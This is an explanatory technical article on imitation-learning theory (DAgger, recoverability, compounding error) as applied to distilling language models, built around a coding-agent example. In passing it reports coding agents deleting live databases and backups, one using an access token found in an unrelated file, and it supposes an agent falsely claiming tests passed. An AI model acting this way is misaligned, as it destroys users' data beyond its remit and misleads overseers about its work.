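# What interactive imitation theory implies for training language models on their own rollouts

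## What does it mean to train a language model on its own rollouts?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by copying an expert. It developed in robotics, where showing a machine how to do something is often easier than programming it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists ALVINN among the field's earliest successes. In that 1988 project at Carnegie Mellon University, a small neural network learned to drive a vehicle from images. With language models, the expert is usually a stronger model, called the teacher, and the learner, called the student, copies the teacher's text.

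The simplest way to train a student model to imitate a teacher is to collect the teacher's answers and train the student to reproduce them. In interactive imitation learning, the student attempts the task itself, and the teacher then responds to what the student did, including things the teacher would never have done. Since 2023, developers have trained language models in roughly this way and called it on-policy distillation. They often justify it with theorems from 2011, before large language models existed.

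### Text as a series of decisions

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. To apply a theorem about sequential decisions to this process, we need to define a state, an action, and a transition from one state to the next. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the standard definitions. The state is the prefix, which is the prompt plus everything written so far. The action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the prefix. Writing stops when the model picks a special end token.

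This decision problem is unusual by the standards of robotics. The prefix and the chosen token completely determine the next prefix, with none of the randomness that slipping or wind adds to a robot's movements. The number of possible actions is huge, at 32,000 to 128,000 tokens per step according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The state also includes every earlier token, so a wrong word at token 12 is still in the prefix at token 12,000, and the model can't undo it the way a car can steer back into its lane.

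A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A language model already is one, since its output at every step is a list of probabilities for the next token. Write $\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability of token $y_t$ after prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. The probability of a whole response is the product of these:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

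A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete run of the policy, from the prompt to the last token. The horizon, $H$, is the number of decisions in the rollout.

What counts as one decision is partly a choice. For agents that use tools, *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole turn as one action, consisting of some reasoning and perhaps a command. The environment runs the command and returns an observation, such as a file's contents or an error message. The next state is the history with the turn and the observation added, so the transition now depends on the outside world as well as on the model's words. A run of 40 turns with 500 tokens each has a horizon $H$ of 40 if each turn is an action and 20,000 if each token is, so guarantees that depend on $H$ differ greatly between the two.

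The last ingredient is reward, a number that measures how well things went. A robot might earn some reward at every step, such as for staying close to a desired path, and its score is the sum. A language model usually gets a single reward at the end of its text. In Han and Hu's formulation, every token before the last one gets zero, and Li and colleagues give a coding agent 1 if it solved the task and 0 if it did not. If each of 40 steps can earn up to 1 point, a learner that goes wrong early can lose nearly 40 points, whereas with a single reward of up to 1 point at the end it can lose at most 1, however long the run.

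A single reward also carries little information. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an essay that helped popularize the method, gives the example of a student that wrongly answers 21 to an arithmetic problem. Reinforcement learning, which trains on reward alone, makes that rollout less likely but does not show whether the student did the operations in the wrong order or miscalculated.

### Recordings and live correction

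The standard way to copy from recordings is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) writes its loss as

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,\,a^*) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a fixed dataset of prefixes $s$, each with the token $a^*$ that actually came next, and $\theta$ stands for the student's adjustable weights. Minimizing the loss raises the probability of the recorded token. When the recordings come from an expert, roboticists call the same procedure behavior cloning.

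A student trained on demonstrations learns from prefixes the expert wrote, but after training it has to continue from prefixes it wrote itself. When it learns the 300th token of a demonstration, for example, it sees the expert's first 299 tokens, even if it would have written different ones. Suppose that at each turn the student has a 1% chance of doing something the expert never does. The chance of this happening at least once in 40 turns is $1 - 0.99^{40}$, or about 33%, and from then on every prefix contains something that was missing from the training data. More demonstrations help, but Osa and colleagues point out that covering every possible situation is usually impractical. Thinking Machines compares training on demonstrations to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves in positions a novice will rarely reach.

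Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) provide some direct evidence of the drift in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. They ran coding agents 50 times on each of ten problems, converted the history at every turn into a vector, and measured how far the students' histories were from those of the expert whose runs they had trained on. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and kept climbing. An unfamiliar history does not necessarily lead to failure, because a model trained on a lot of flawed code may handle its own flawed code well.

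Interactive imitation addresses the drift by collecting labels in the states the student reaches. Most such methods are modeled on DAgger, a 2011 algorithm that runs the learner, asks the expert what it would have done in each state the learner reached, adds the answers to the dataset and retrains. Li and colleagues follow it closely for coding agents. At each turn of a run, either the student or the teacher acts, chosen at random, with the teacher acting less often as training goes on. The teacher supplies the action it would take at every turn, even when the student's action is executed. Lauffer and colleagues follow DAgger more loosely. Their student starts the run, the expert takes over at a random turn and finishes it, and the student trains only on the expert's part.

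Training is on-policy when it uses states that the current student reached, and off-policy otherwise. Song and Zheng (2026) note in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that a rollout from last week's version of the student was on-policy when it was collected but is now stale. Having the teacher score it again updates the labels, but the states still come from the old student.

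Training a model on its own rollouts is imitation when the signal comes from an expert's behavior in the states those rollouts reach. Using the model's own rollouts is not enough, because reinforcement learning is on-policy too.

### Forward and reverse KL

On-policy distillation needs a measure of how far the student is from the teacher. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. It can be computed in two directions, which generally give different values.

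Take a coding agent that has just written "edit src/", and suppose that only two tokens can come next, "parser" and "lexer". The teacher gives "parser" 0.99 and "lexer" 0.01. The student gives each 0.5. Forward KL averages with the teacher's probabilities:

$$0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.5} \approx 0.64$$

Reverse KL turns the ratio over and averages with the student's:

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61$$

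Reverse KL is larger here because the student picks "lexer" half the time and the teacher almost never does. If the two models' numbers were swapped, the teacher would pick each word half the time and the student would pick "parser" 99% of the time. Forward KL would then be 1.61 and reverse KL 0.64, because forward KL is the direction that penalizes the student for rarely picking a word the teacher often uses.

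Forward and reverse KL are both zero if the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice between them matters most when the student can't. Osa and colleagues illustrate this with a target with two peaks and a model that can have only one. Minimizing forward KL spreads the model across both peaks, while minimizing reverse KL concentrates it on one.

Over whole responses, forward KL averages over text that the teacher writes, and reverse KL averages over text that the student writes. The SFT loss on the teacher's text therefore equals forward KL plus a constant that the student cannot affect. But a developer can choose the direction of the KL separately from the source of the prefixes, for example by computing forward KL at prefixes that the student wrote. Song and Zheng describe a method called GKD that varies both.

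### What the teacher can send back

Suppose the student samples "lexer", but the bug is in the parser. How much the student can learn from this mistake depends on the form of the feedback.

| Feedback | At this step | Does it name a better action? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full next-token distribution | "parser" 0.99, "lexer" 0.01 | Yes, with a weight on every alternative | Access to all the teacher's probabilities, over a shared vocabulary |
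| Probability of the sampled token | "lexer" 0.01 | No | One probability per token |
| Rewritten action | "edit src/parser" | Yes, one | Text output only |
| Preference label | "The other run was better" | No | Two outputs and a judge |

Thinking Machines compute the training signal from the sampled token alone, as the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token divided by the student's. For "lexer" this is $\ln(0.01/0.5)$, or −3.9. If the student had sampled "parser", it would have been +0.7. The average over the student's own choices is −1.61, the negative of the reverse KL, so on average the single-token signal pushes in the same direction as the full calculation.

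A low score for one token identifies the better choice when there are only two tokens, but not when there are 100,000. Song and Zheng explain that when an update makes the sampled token less likely, the raw scores of all the other tokens rise in proportion to the probability the student already gave them. If the student gave "parser" almost no probability, the correction barely raises its score.

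A rewritten action avoids that problem and works with closed commercial models, which do not expose their full probabilities. Li and colleagues list this as an advantage over on-policy distillation. However, the teacher has to write out each correction, whereas scoring existing text takes a single pass through the model. A preference label gives the least information of these. When it compares two complete runs, it ranks them but does not identify the turn where the worse one went wrong, and both may be bad.

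None of this feedback establishes whether an answer is true. Token scores in particular depend on the prefix, so they can leave a wrong answer unpenalized. Thinking Machines gives an example in which a student treats a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic and gets it wrong. The teacher's scores penalize the phrases that led to the error but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from what the student had already written.

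### A coding agent with forty turns

Our recurring example is a coding agent that receives a bug report and access to a company's codebase. It has 40 turns to search, read, edit, run commands and submit a fix, and it receives a reward of 1 if the fix passes a hidden set of tests and 0 otherwise. Forty turns is a realistic length; Lauffer and colleagues put the upper end for such tasks at around 80. The agent can make three mistakes.

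The student can edit the wrong file. Li and colleagues had an AI judge classify the failures of six coding agents. Among submitted patches that did not work, the judge attributed 16% to 25% to editing the wrong file, depending on the agent. Lauffer and colleagues, with a different judge and different categories, got less than 6%, so the exact rate is uncertain. The rate matters less than the fact that a competent teacher can repair the damage. In one of Lauffer and colleagues' runs, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug. The teacher then took over, found it, and wrote and tested a working patch.

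The model can delete the only copy of some data, and similar losses have been reported. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, said a coding agent found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted a live database volume along with its backups. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (October 2026) describes a similar loss at a Swedish television production, where the backup system had failed. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor" and not AI. The raw footage survived, so the makers could edit the season again. In the running example no copy survives, so a teacher that takes over at the next turn cannot restore the data.

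The agent can also report that all tests pass when it never ran them. This misleads whoever reads the report, though the codebase may be fine. If the patch happens to work, the agent still gets a reward of 1, because the hidden tests check the code, not the report.

DAgger guarantees that total error grows linearly with the horizon rather than quadratically, but only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. Recovery seems possible after a wrong edit but not after a deletion, and it is unclear what recovery from a false report would mean. The guarantee also requires labels that identify the right action, which only some of the feedback in the table provides. The question is therefore which theorems apply to each kind of feedback and each kind of mistake.

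## What do the no-regret and recoverability theorems prove?

The case for interactive imitation rests on two worst-case bounds. One limits how much reward a learner can lose by copying recordings of an expert, and the other limits how much it can lose when an expert labels the states the learner reaches. Both bounds depend on how often the learner disagrees with the expert. The horizon H below can count tokens or turns, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

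### Why copying recordings can cost εH²

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the losses of behavior cloning can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose that the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Let ε be the rate at which the learner disagrees with it, averaged over the states that the expert visits. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of a policy and $\pi^E$ is the expert, then

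$$J(\pi^E) - J(\pi) \le \epsilon H^2$$

The square comes from two factors of H. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, it visits only states the expert could also have reached, so its chance of ever disagreeing is at most the sum of its error rates over the H steps, which is εH. After that, it may be in states missing from the training data, where it could do anything. It can then lose every remaining point, up to H, so its expected loss is at most εH × H = εH².

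*Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024) gives a three-state example in which a learner loses almost exactly this much. From the start state, one action leads to a good state worth 1 point per step, and the other leads to a bad state worth nothing. The expert goes to the good state and stays there, earning H − 1 points. The learner picks the wrong action at the start with probability εH and copies the expert perfectly in the good state, so its average error on the expert's states is ε. The expert would leave the bad state at once, but it never visits that state, so its demonstrations include no example of leaving, and the learner stays there to the end. The learner's expected loss is εH(H − 1).

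With ε = 0.001 and H = 1000, the learner takes the wrong turn every time and loses all 999 points, even though its training error is only one state in a thousand.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example by Kääriäinen that is closer to writing text. A model learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but at test time it has to use its own previous output. By the paper's formula, an error rate of 0.001 in training can lead to about 284 mistakes in a sequence of 1,000 items, compared with one if errors did not affect later items. The formula applies to a task in which one error makes every later answer wrong until a second error makes them right again.

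The square depends on how the task pays. A longer run gives the learner more chances to slip and, if every step pays, more to lose after a slip. With a coding agent's single reward of at most 1, the same argument limits the loss to εH. For 40 turns and an error rate of 1%, that is 0.4, whereas εH² would be a meaningless 16. The quadratic bound may also be too pessimistic for a learner that trains with the log loss of SFT and can represent the expert exactly, as Foster, Block and Misra argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*

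### How DAgger works

The 2011 paper introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, as a remedy. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Start with an empty dataset and any initial policy.
2. Run a mixture of the expert and the learner. At each step, the expert chooses the action with probability β and the learner with probability 1 − β.
3. Have the expert label every state in those runs with the action it would take, no matter who acted there.
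4. Add the labels to the dataset and train a new learner on all of it.
5. Go back to step 2 with a smaller β. After N rounds, return the learner that does best on validation runs.

Ross and colleagues usually set β to 1 in the first round, so the first dataset consists of ordinary demonstrations. After that, β can drop straight to 0 or shrink gradually, for instance by half each round. A gradual decline keeps poor early learners from filling the dataset with states that a better learner would never visit. The theory only requires the average of β over all rounds to approach 0.

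Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on two video games. In a kart race on a floating track, a learner trained by behavior cloning on a human's laps kept falling off however many laps it saw, because the laps were much alike and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds of training, DAgger produced a learner that never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the behavior-cloning learner often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and its recordings did not show how to get unstuck.

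The DAgger paper's third experiment, on handwriting recognition, was the closest to language modeling. The learner read a word letter by letter and used its guess for the previous letter as an input. A learner trained with the correct previous letter got 83.6% of characters right, and one trained with DAgger got 85.5%. The paper points out that the learner's own output made up only a small part of its input in this task, whereas a language model reads back everything it has written so far.

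### From disagreements to lost reward

The proof of DAgger's guarantee first bounds the lost reward in terms of how often the learner disagrees with the expert on the learner's own states. It then shows that DAgger makes such disagreements rare.

Imagine H + 1 runs of the same task. In run k, the learner makes the first k decisions and the expert makes the rest, so run 0 belongs entirely to the expert and run H entirely to the learner. Runs k − 1 and k differ only in who makes decision k, and the expert finishes both. Adding up all H differences gives the total gap between expert and learner. This is the performance difference lemma, which Swamy (2026), in *Efficient Interactive Learning*, credits to Kakade and Langford:

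$$J(\pi^E) - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s_t, a_t \sim \pi}\left[V^E_t(s_t) - Q^E_t(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $V^E_t(s)$ is the expected reward if the expert acts from state $s$ at step $t$ onward. $Q^E_t(s,a)$ is the expected reward if action $a$ comes first and the expert then takes over. The states $s_t$ are those the learner reaches.

Each term is zero when the learner picks the expert's action. When it picks another, the term is at most the recoverability constant:

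$$\mu = \max_{t,\,s,\,a}\left[V^E_t(s) - Q^E_t(s,a)\right]$$

The recoverability constant μ is the largest expected loss of reward from a single wrong action if the expert takes over right after it. Ross and colleagues consider only states the learner can reach. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) covers all states and also limits how much an action can gain over the expert's. Under either definition, a learner that disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of its *own* states loses at most μHε over H steps.

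### Why training on all the data works

The remaining problem is to find a learner that rarely disagrees with the expert on its own states. This is awkward, because those states change whenever the learner does. Ross and colleagues treat training as a repeated game. In round $i$ the learner commits to a policy $\hat\pi_i$, and the loss $\ell_i(\pi)$ is the rate at which a policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert on the states that $\hat\pi_i$ visits. (This sets β to 0 for now.) A training procedure is no-regret if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight:

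$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\hat\pi_i) - \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\pi) \le \gamma_N, \qquad \gamma_N \to 0$$

Swamy illustrates the idea with a small game, in which losses alternate between two patterns:

| Option | Loss in odd rounds | Loss in even rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A learner that always picks whatever did best in the previous round alternates between A and B and loses 1 every time. A procedure called follow-the-leader picks the option with the lowest total loss so far. After two rounds, A and B each have a total of 1 and C has 0.02, so follow-the-leader picks C and stays with it. Its average loss then approaches 0.01, the lowest average of any fixed option.

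DAgger is follow-the-leader applied to policies, because the policy with the lowest error on the pooled dataset is also the one with the lowest total loss over the past rounds. Follow-the-leader is no-regret if the losses are strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with no flat parts), but not for every kind of loss.

Now let $\epsilon_N$ be the error of the best fixed policy on the states from all N rounds. By the no-regret property, the learners' errors on their own states average at most $\epsilon_N + \gamma_N$. At least one learner does no worse than this average, and for that learner

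$$J(\pi^E) - J(\hat\pi) \le \mu H \epsilon_N + O(1)$$

where O(1) stands for a leftover amount that does not grow with the horizon. The number of rounds has to be roughly proportional to μH, up to logarithmic factors.

Mixing in the expert adds a correction. If the expert acts with probability β at each step, the chance that it acts at least once in a run of H steps is at most βH. At H = 1000, the mixed runs are sure to resemble the learner's own only when β is well below 1/1000. If β starts at 1 and halves each round, it first drops below 1/1000 in round 11.

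For ε = 0.001 and H = 1000, the behavior cloning bound εH² is 1000, the largest possible loss. With μ = 2, the DAgger bound μHε is 2, plus the leftover amount. This comparison somewhat favors DAgger, because ε for behavior cloning is the error on the expert's states alone, while ε for DAgger is the error of one policy on the states of every learner produced during training, which may be much harder to keep at 0.001.

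With a limited number of runs per round, the basic version of the theorem also needs on the order of μ²H² rounds, or 4 million here before constants. Ross and colleagues used 20 rounds in their experiments, so the algorithm can work well with far fewer rounds than the proof requires.

### A car that can steer back and a car beside a cliff

Suppose a car earns 1 point for every step that it finishes in its lane. A wrong turn of the wheel puts it on the shoulder, where a guardrail stops it from going farther, and the expert needs two steps to bring it back. The car earns nothing for the wrong step or the first recovery step, but it finishes the second in its lane, so it loses 2 points. A mistake on the way back loses no more than that, so μ = 2 however long the road is.

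If the guardrail is replaced with a cliff, a wrong turn at the first step loses all H points, even if the best driver takes over immediately. So μ = H, and the DAgger bound becomes εH², the same as for behavior cloning.

The cliff increases the loss itself, not just the bound in the proof. A learner with a 0.1% chance of driving off at each of 1,000 steps loses about 368 points on average, even though its error rate on its own states is as low as in the guardrail example, where the loss is at most 2. Swamy proves more generally that when mistakes are irreversible, a learner can keep its loss linear in the horizon only if its errors become rarer as the horizon grows.

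For our coding agent, the total reward is at most 1, so μ is at most 1 too. Suppose the teacher would fix the bug 90% of the time from a clean start, and 88% of the time after the student has edited the wrong file. The edit then lowers the expected reward by 0.02. If no possible mistake is worse, μ is 0.02, and 40 turns with a 1% error rate give a DAgger bound of 0.008, compared with 0.4 for behavior cloning. If the student can also delete data that the fix requires, μ rises to 0.9 and the DAgger bound to 0.36, which is only slightly better than the bound for behavior cloning.

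Because μ is a maximum, one state where a disastrous action is possible makes it large for the whole task. Swamy also derives a finer bound that weights each disagreement by the harm the worst action in that state could do. This bound is tighter for a learner that errs only in states where no action does much harm, but it helps less with a coding agent that has a command line, because the agent can delete files at almost any turn.

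A large μ does not prove that the learner will fail, though. Swamy notes that a learner may perform well in states where the expert would struggle. The bound still penalizes the learner for reaching those states, because it is calculated as if the expert took over from there.

If the reward is 1 for each action that matches the expert's, μ is at most 1 in every environment. One wrong action loses at most 1 point, because an expert that takes over afterwards always agrees with itself. Ross and colleagues mention this case, and it matters for distillation, where the training loss measures agreement with a teacher. A linear guarantee on the number of disagreements holds even when one mistake can ruin the task, but a linear guarantee on task performance requires μ to be small under the task's own reward.

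### Weighting mistakes by their cost

A learner can agree closely with an expert and still drive badly. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) point out that an expert might steer straight after its car has gone over a cliff. Steering straight is very easy to imitate, so a learner that drives off the cliff immediately could agree with the expert almost perfectly. DAgger might select this policy over one that stays on a difficult road but makes frequent small errors.

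Their algorithm, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), measures how serious each mistake is. It runs the current learner up to a random step, tries an action, and lets the expert finish the run. The total cost from that step onward becomes the action's label. The algorithm then trains a new policy to choose low-cost actions, using the data from all rounds as DAgger does. In the car examples, DAgger counts drifting onto the shoulder and driving off the cliff as one error each. AggreVaTe would assign them costs of 2 and up to 1000, so a learner too simple to avoid both would learn to drift onto the shoulder rather than drive off the cliff.

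The resulting guarantee has the form

$$J(\pi^E) - J(\hat\pi) \le H\left(\epsilon_{\text{class}} + \epsilon_{\text{regret}}\right) + \text{a term that vanishes as } N \text{ grows}$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the average cost per decision of the best available policy's mistakes, and $\epsilon_{\text{regret}}$ is the average regret. There is no separate μ, because both errors are already in units of reward. This does not remove the cliff. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, show that the error from limited data still scales with the largest possible cost of an action, so the total can again be quadratic in the horizon. They also identify an advantage over plain imitation: if the expert is not optimal, the cost labels can reveal better actions, and the learner can end up surpassing it.

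Each label requires the expert to finish a run but evaluates only one action. If the learner tries actions uniformly at random, one version of Ross and Bagnell's bound includes a factor of $2\sqrt{|A|}$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that factor is about 632. The expert also finishes runs in the coding work of Lauffer and colleagues, but their student learns from the expert's actions rather than from the costs of its own actions.

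AggreVaTe can also fail because the expert is too good. Ross and Bagnell describe a short road between cliffs and a longer, safe one. The expert drives the short road without trouble, so the labels make it look like a good choice. If no policy available to the learner can drive that road, the learner may still take it and eventually fall, even though it could have managed the long one.

### When no policy fits the expert

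The short road is an extreme case of misspecification, in which no policy in the learner's class matches the expert. In DAgger's guarantee, $\epsilon_N$ then stays above zero however long training continues. Li and Zhang analyze this case, which theorists call agnostic or nonrealizable. For a learner drawn at random from the N rounds, they state the bound

$$\mathbb{E}\left[J(\pi^E) - J(\hat\pi)\right] \le H\left(\mu \cdot \text{Bias} + \frac{\text{expected total regret}}{N}\right)$$

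The bias is the lowest disagreement with the expert that a single policy can reach on the worst mixture of states from N different learners. If the bias is 1%, with μ = 2 and H = 1000, the bound never falls below 20 points. A small student might be able to copy its teacher on clean prefixes or on prefixes full of its own errors, but not on both at once.

The average regret may not shrink either. Li and Zhang prove that, for some tasks, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds for any learner that always picks a policy from its original class. This can happen with only two policies. Suppose each leads to states where it is wrong and the other is right. The learner is then wrong whichever one it picks. In hindsight, one of the two would have been right at least half the time, so the average regret never approaches zero.

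Li and Zhang solve this by letting the learner mix policies at random. Tossing a coin between A and B at every step gives the right action half the time in either set of states, which is as good as the best fixed policy. Their efficient algorithms of this kind reduce the average regret to a chosen level $r$ using on the order of $1/r^2$ expert labels. For a regret of 0.01, that is 10,000 labels, ignoring constant factors.

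Ross and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by assuming convex losses. But developers usually have to replace the error rate with a different loss to get convexity, and Li and Zhang warn that when no policy fits, minimizing the replacement can produce a very different model than minimizing the error rate would. For AggreVaTe, Agarwal and colleagues note that the loss from a poor fit depends on which policies training passes through, and that the loss per decision can grow with the horizon. In that case the total loss is again quadratic in the horizon, even with unlimited data.

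### What the guarantee assumes

DAgger improves on behavior cloning in these bounds only if μ is much smaller than the reward at stake. The guarantee also depends on the following assumptions:

1. The expert can answer in any state that the learner reaches, including states it would never enter itself. A fixed set of recordings cannot provide this.

2. The expert's label is right there. The theorem compares the learner with the expert, so a learner that copies a bad expert can satisfy it perfectly. If the expert is good in familiar states and bad in strange ones, μ is large, because a mistake that leads to a strange state is hard to recover from. If a label differs from what the expert would actually do, the theorem no longer covers the training at all.

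3. The expert has one action per state. Language models usually sample from several plausible tokens. If a teacher gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, an identical student that samples independently will disagree with it half the time. A guarantee for such a teacher has to compare probabilities, as Swamy's finer bound does.

4. Some policy in the class fits the expert on all the states visited during training. Fitting the expert's own demonstrations is not enough.

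5. The optimizer is no-regret. Ross and colleagues take this property from earlier work on strongly convex losses, but the loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights.

6. Training starts match deployment starts. The performance difference lemma compares expert and learner from the same distribution of first states. For a language model these are the prompts, so the theorem does not apply to a new kind of request.

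7. The developer deploys the best learner from the N rounds or picks one at random. The guarantee does not generally cover the last one. If 999 learners have an error rate of 0.05% and the last has 50%, the average is still about 0.1%. According to Ross and Bagnell's 2014 analysis, the last learner is safe to use if the distribution of states that the learners visit settles down as training proceeds.

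## Do errors compound in models trained on fixed demonstrations?

Two arguments support the idea that errors compound in language models. The first is the quadratic bound, εH². Yann LeCun presented the second, which is simpler, in 2023 on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If a model has a small chance ε of going wrong at each token, the probability that it produces H tokens without a mistake is (1 − ε)^H. For ε = 0.001, this probability is 37% at 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% at 10,000.

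Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this kind of calculation assumes the model is equally accurate at every step, whatever happened before, and never corrects a mistake. They also solve the formula for the number of steps a model can complete at a given error rate. A model with a 1% error rate has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and cutting the rate to 0.1% raises that to 693, so small gains in accuracy allow much longer runs.

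LeCun's formula does not depend on how the model was trained. A DAgger student with the same $\epsilon$ and the same inability to recover would fail just as often. The quadratic bound, by contrast, is a worst case for learners that copy recorded demonstrations. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) shows informally how the bound follows from LeCun's two assumptions. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and a learner that never recovers can lose all the reward from the remaining steps.

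Both arguments take the error rate ε as given. But a developer chooses the number of demonstrations rather than ε, and the resulting ε may depend on H. In the three-state example from the previous section, a learner with a tiny ε loses almost everything. But Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning loses nothing on that example after a single demonstration, because the demonstration includes the correct first move.

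### Estimating whole trajectories

Foster and colleagues therefore ask how much reward a learner loses after training on $n$ demonstrations. Suppose the learner picks its policy from a finite set Π. In the older analysis, its average error per step falls to about $\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The lost reward is then at most RH times this error, where R is the largest possible total reward. Longer demonstrations contain more examples but don't generally improve the bound on error per step, because the steps within a demonstration are not independent.

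Foster and colleagues measure error per run instead. The SFT loss on one demonstration is a sum of $-\ln \pi$ over its tokens, which equals $-\ln$ of the probability of the whole demonstration. Minimizing it selects the policy that makes the complete demonstrations most likely. Standard statistical theory limits how far such an estimate can be from the truth, in terms of the squared Hellinger distance:

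$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_{o}\left(\sqrt{P(o)}-\sqrt{Q(o)}\right)^2$$

Here $o$ runs over all possible trajectories. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they never produce the same trajectory. For the earlier choice between "parser" and "lexer", it is 0.45. Unlike KL divergence, it is symmetric and always finite.

If Π contains the expert's policy (the realizable case), then with probability at least 1 − δ

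$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

and if the expert is also deterministic, the lost reward is at most $4R \cdot D_H^2$. Together these give

$$J(\pi^E) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations, δ = 0.01 and a pass/fail reward, the learner loses at most 0.15, whether the answers have 100 tokens or 10,000.

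The bound that counts policies is useless for real language models. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has so many possible settings that bringing the bound below 1 would require about 90 billion demonstrations. Foster and colleagues have versions for infinite classes that count only policies that differ noticeably. The more useful result for language models is the bound $4R \cdot D_H^2$, which holds for any student, however it was trained.

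### How the proof avoids error amplification

Suppose we run one policy and, at every state, have the other policy also pick an action without carrying it out. Let ρ be the probability that the two policies pick different actions at least once during the run. The proof has three steps.

1. The lost reward is at most Rρ. Runs without any disagreement contribute equally to both policies' expected reward, and each of the others can cost at most R.

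2. ρ is the same whichever policy is in control. The probability of a run without disagreement is

$$1-\rho = \sum_{\text{runs}} P(s_1)\prod_{t} \pi^E(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)$$

and swapping the two policies leaves this product unchanged.

3. If the expert is deterministic, ρ is at most $4D_H^2$.

The symmetry in step 2 removes the extra factor of H. The chance of at least one error in a run is the same on the learner's states as on the expert's, even though the learner's *average* error can be far higher on its own states, which is the usual argument for DAgger.

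The bound holds even if the learner never recovers from its first mistake, because it already counts any run with a mistake as losing the full R. With enough demonstrations, few runs contain a mistake. If ρ is 10% and the mistakes fall evenly across the run, ε is about 0.1/H, or 1 in 1,000 for a 100-token answer and 1 in 100,000 for a 10,000-token answer. LeCun's formula, (1 − ε)^H, is correct, but it gives about 90% in both cases because ε shrinks under these conditions as answers get longer.

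### Shared weights and a 10,000-token answer

H can still matter through the size of Π. If a learner had separate weights for each step, $\ln|\Pi|$ would be H times as large. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns at token 50 also helps at token 5,000.

Rajaraman and colleagues analyze policies that are tables with a separate entry for each state, so the policies contain no information about states that never came up in training. They prove that when every step can earn points, any learner will, on some tasks, score on the order of $|S|H^2/N$ points below the expert after $N$ runs, where $|S|$ is the number of states. This holds even if the learner can query the expert during those runs.

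The next table compares upper bounds for a deterministic expert, omitting constants and a small logarithmic factor. In the table, ℓ is the logarithm of the number of candidate policies for one step.

| Training method | Same weights at every step | Separate weights for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Rℓ/n | RHℓ/n |
| DAgger with log loss | μHℓ/n | μHℓ/n |

With separate weights, DAgger has the better bound whenever the recoverability constant μ is smaller than R. With shared weights, it has the better bound only when μH is smaller than R. For a 10,000-token answer with one pass/fail reward, the shared-weights condition requires μ to be below roughly 1/10,000, which means that no token could lower the chance of passing by more than about 0.01 percentage points if the teacher took over right after it. A wrong digit in a final answer lowers it by far more if the answer cannot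 be retracted.

For the coding agent's 40-turn horizon, the threshold is 1/40, or 0.025. In the earlier example, the loss from editing the wrong file was 0.02, just below the threshold, while the loss from deleting the only copy of the data was 0.9, far above it. The previous section's bounds of 0.008 for DAgger and 0.4 for behavior cloning assumed that both methods had the same error rate. If they instead have the same number of runs, the bounds are 0.8ℓ/n for DAgger and ℓ/n for behavior cloning, which differ little.

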